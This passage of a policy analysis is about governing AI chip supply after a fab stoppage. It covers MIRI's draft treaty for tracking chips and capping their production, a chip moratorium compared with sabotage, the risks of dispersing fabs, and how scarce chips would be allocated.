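Scher and colleagues would judge a tracking system by the absolute number of chips it misses rather than the share it covers, because a secret project needs a certain amount of computing power however much everyone else has. The number of untracked chips is the same in every row of the table. A stoppage would not create more of them, but it would make the existing ones more useful to a government that wanted to overtake its rivals, because the rivals could no longer stay ahead by adding chips.

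The proposed treaty starts with existing chips. Within 120 days, members would list every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a declared facility. They would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. These rules don't require fabs to be running, so they would work as well during a long loss of chip production as they would today.

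Finding the chips would be harder than listing them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centers with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be difficult to find. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban on advanced AI might stockpile and hide chips beforehand. Fear of a fab stoppage would give them another reason to do so.

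A long loss of fab capacity would give engineers time to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms. If fabs took three years to rebuild, the mechanisms might be ready before mass production resumed, and governments could require them on every chip from the new lines. Engineers could also add mechanisms to existing chips, which Scher and colleagues think would take one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Without a register of those chips, someone would have to find them first.

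### Inspecting, capping and closing fabs by agreement

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty that would let governments limit chip production without attacking anyone. An international technical body would monitor AI chips from the start of fabrication, through memory, packaging, testing and assembly, until they reached a declared data center. Any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If the owner closed a plant or converted it to other products, inspectors would oversee the change and then leave.

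The executive council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, allowing enough to replace old ones and modestly increase the total. The cap would keep any country from building up enough chips to leave the treaty and develop superintelligence before others could react.

A cap at replacement level could be severe. The world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s in May 2026. If owners replaced a quarter of them each year, they would need 5 million, less than a quarter of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia alone in 2026. The cap would have roughly the same effect as a very large fab stoppage, except that buyers would know the schedule in advance.

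The simplest version is a chip production moratorium, one of the plans that Barnett and colleagues describe, in which governments would stop making new AI chips everywhere. Each side would only have to confirm that its rival is not making advanced chips, so neither would face the hardest part of monitoring AI, which is working out what a running chip is doing. Barnett and colleagues graded the monitoring of new fab construction and the verified closure of existing fabs "high," meaning no technological obstacle, since satellites and electricity data can reveal both. They graded inspecting a working fab to check that it makes only permitted chips "medium," meaning that it would still take significant effort to put into practice.

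Barnett and colleagues suggest that a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps without limits on existing chips or research. That now looks much too optimistic. If the stock of chips has doubled every nine months since the paper appeared in July 2025, a halt in December 2026 would leave the world with about 3.7 times as much computing power as a halt at publication would have. A single data center with 100,000 H100s could reach the treaty's banned training size in under three hours. Software would also keep improving, and the July 2026 model of lost computing power estimated a delay of years, not decades. Barnett and colleagues did warn that the plan depends on how soon governments enact it.

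A moratorium and a successful sabotage campaign might cut chip output by the same amount, but the main difference between them is consent. Under an agreement, each government accepts the limit because its rival does too, and governments can compensate fab owners and decide which products to spare. Inspectors can tell AI chips from phone chips by the AI chips' large memory and specialized arithmetic circuits, so an agreement could halt AI chips and still allow phone chips. Sabotage of a fab would probably stop both.

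Taiwan would have to consent, though it could not join most treaties because few countries recognize it. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets inspectors into its nuclear plants under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

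An agreed closure is also easier to reverse, because owners can shut machines down in sequence and maintain them. Sabotage can be reversible too, but the attacker can't be sure how much damage it will do.

However, closures that are easier to reverse are harder to verify. A fab with its power cut is easy to spot from outside but slow to restart. Keeping the air and temperature systems running would allow a much faster restart, but the fab would still use a good part of its normal electricity, so outsiders would need inspectors inside to be sure that it was idle. The "high" grade for verified closure therefore fits a fab with its power off much better than one with these systems running.

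A country that can restart its fabs can also break out of the agreement. A warm fab could deliver finished wafers perhaps four to six months after its owner broke the seals, since fabrication alone takes three months or more. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose monitoring instead to keep the benefits of existing AI, and accepted that a country could then break out faster.

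An agreement also gives both governments information they would lose after an act of sabotage. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of designated missile plants for 13 years, and could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Similar monitoring at a fab would show both governments how many wafers went in and where the chips went. After an attack, the attacker would have to guess how much production it had stopped, and the victim would have good reason to hide both the damage and its remaining chips.

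Even a short outage would test such a system. When Fab 28 exploded, Intel's engineers spent weeks working out which unfinished wafers they could still use. Under a treaty, inspectors would need to know this too, because a company could report good wafers as ruined and divert them. Counting ruined wafers would be routine after a power cut but much more contentious if the fab's owner suspected a treaty partner of causing the outage.

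A long loss of fab capacity would make a production cap easier to accept, because fabs would be making few AI chips anyway. But the most likely cause is a war, and Barnett argues that a war between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy on AI infeasible and could push both countries to develop AI faster for military advantage. A long loss caused by an earthquake would be a much better opportunity for a treaty.

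If only one side's chip supply were damaged, the two governments would disagree about the cap, because each would want it set at the point most favorable to itself. Suppose the treaty froze each country's stock of chips just after the United States had lost its supply from Taiwan. Washington would still be far ahead and might accept, but Beijing, whose fabs were still running, would want to use that advantage before signing. If China's fabs were damaged instead, Beijing would insist on rebuilding first.

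MIRI's treaty does not rule out force. If sanctions failed to stop a country from building superintelligence, members could disrupt its work by other means. Barnett and colleagues also write that a state could impose a chip moratorium unilaterally as a last resort, and that this possibility might encourage rivals to cooperate. A government can close fabs in its own territory by law, but to stop a rival's fabs it would have to withhold tools and parts or attack the fabs. The plan would then look much like MAIM, except that under a treaty the rival would already have agreed to the rule it was breaking.

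### Resilience against control

Chip production is easy to monitor and disrupt because it is concentrated. Spreading it out makes disruption less damaging but gives inspectors more places to watch.

Barnett calls the narrow chip supply chain a "governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it with export controls on chipmaking tools. He thinks monitoring production at a few fabs is considerably easier than finding chips after they are sold. He also considers the loss of that ability hard to reverse, since a country with its own fabs is unlikely to give them up. Nobody knows in advance how much spread of fabs is too much, so he recommends acting early.

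The argument for dispersing chip fabs starts with the risk of losing Taiwan's. An agreement that relies on inspecting those fabs would have little to inspect if they stopped operating, and governments would then rebuild in a hurry, in several countries, with national security rather than inspection in mind. If governments planned the dispersal in advance, they could settle the inspection rules before the new fabs opened. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that data centers spread across allied countries would be more resilient than any single site, and much the same is true of fabs.

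Hypothetical numbers illustrate the tradeoff between concentrating chip production and spreading it out. Suppose each fab site has a 5 percent chance of a serious stoppage each year, and inspectors have a 2 percent chance of missing diverted chips at each site. With all production at one site, the chance of losing at least half of the world's output is 5 percent, and the chance of missed diversion is 2 percent. With production split equally among five sites, the chance of losing at least half falls to about 0.1 percent, but the chance of missed diversion at one or more sites rises to nearly 10 percent.

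Dispersing fabrication would protect against sabotage less than it might seem, because the sites would share suppliers and a single attacker could strike several at once. The loss of control over chips would also be smaller than it might seem, since a diversion from one of five sites would probably involve fewer chips.

The number of sites matters less than who controls them. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 surveillance cameras, so monitoring a few dozen fabs in cooperative countries should be manageable. A single fab in a country that refuses inspectors would be a much bigger problem. Barnett allows for this by recommending, at a minimum, that chipmaking tools go only to countries likely to comply with future verification. New fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany would probably meet that standard, so those projects should do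 little to weaken control over chip production.

China is the hard case, since its separate supply chain is growing mostly for reasons other than Western resilience policy. Export controls slow that growth by denying China tools, but they also give it a strong reason to build its own. The supply chain will stay easy to monitor if the controls work for long enough, but if they fail, China will have fabs and toolmakers that other governments cannot control. It would then have less reason to accept inspection in return for access to foreign technology.

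Spreading fabs among allies would also leave regulators some control further up the supply chain. Every advanced fab outside China would still buy its EUV machines from ASML, and regulators could count those machines even if there were five times as many fabs. But spreading out the fabs would not remove the risk that a long stoppage at ASML would delay new capacity everywhere.

### Who would get the scarce chips

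In a short outage, companies would mostly decide for themselves how to allocate chips. A foundry would deliver late, favor its largest customers and try to catch up the following quarter. Governments sometimes intervene even then. During the car chip shortage of early 2021, Germany's economy minister wrote to his Taiwanese counterpart for help, and TSMC raised its output of the control chips that carmakers needed by about 60 percent that year. TSMC did this by shifting production between products at working fabs, which would not be possible if most of them had stopped.

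If fab capacity were lost for a long time, the United States could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the federal government put some customers ahead of others for scarce goods. The government could direct Nvidia's deliveries or the output of TSMC's plants in Arizona, but it has no such authority over fabs in Taiwan. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing about transformers and other power equipment, warn that such orders can go wrong in a fast-moving industry, and prefer policies that increase supply. That advice applies less well to a long loss of fabs, because new capacity would take years to build and for much of that time someone would have to allocate a nearly fixed supply of chips.

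In a shortage, export licensing would largely determine who gets chips. The January rule on sales to China already gives American customers priority. The November rule requires licenses for five more countries but exempts companies based in the United States, so an American cloud company in Malaysia could get chips more easily than a Malaysian one. Officials who now decide whether a sale is safe would in effect decide who could build AI data centers.

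Allies have no guaranteed place in this system. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have given countries different levels of access to advanced chips, based partly on their security ties with the United States. The government never enforced it, and the November rule formally repealed most of it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a more lasting version that gives allies preferential treatment, perhaps negotiated with them instead of imposed by Washington. Without such a rule, allies would have to bargain for chips during the crisis. In the exercise Leonard described, Washington got all of Taiwan's remaining chips.

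Under the EU's Chips Act of 2023, the European Commission can order certain chip plants in Europe to fill priority orders first during a declared crisis, but Europe makes few AI chips.

Countries that rent computing from abroad could lose access to it even if no existing chips are lost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that nobody can stockpile AI services, and that a provider could cut off foreign customers because of sanctions, a change in company policy or a decision to use scarce capacity elsewhere. Barnett recommends limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and renting them computing over the cloud instead, which keeps the hardware in a few large, trackable data centers. In a shortage, these buyers would depend on a foreign company and its government for access.

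A government could also pool its country's chips in one AI project. In the July 2026 model, this nearly cancels the delay from losing both installed chips and chip production. Concentrated ownership would make pooling easier, since five American companies hold most of the world's AI computing power. It would still be expensive, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues suggest using this power to move chips into monitored facilities.

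Even renting the chips would be expensive for the government. The United States has the equivalent of roughly 14 million H100s, based on its 72 percent share of the world's total in May 2026. Renting 90 percent of them at $15,000 a year each, roughly the normal rate for an H100, would cost about $200 billion a year. Newer chips may rent for less per unit of computing power, but a shortage would push prices up.

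Officials would have little reason to resort to pooling after an earthquake, because rivals would have lost supply too. Pooling is least likely in a short outage, which would end before lawyers had agreed on terms.

Pooling chips would require much of what MIRI's treaty requires: a register of chips, legal authority over their owners and a small number of large sites. The government could then open the sites to inspectors or use them to race in AI. A rival would see only chips moving into guarded buildings, and would have to prepare for a race unless inspectors could check what the chips were running.
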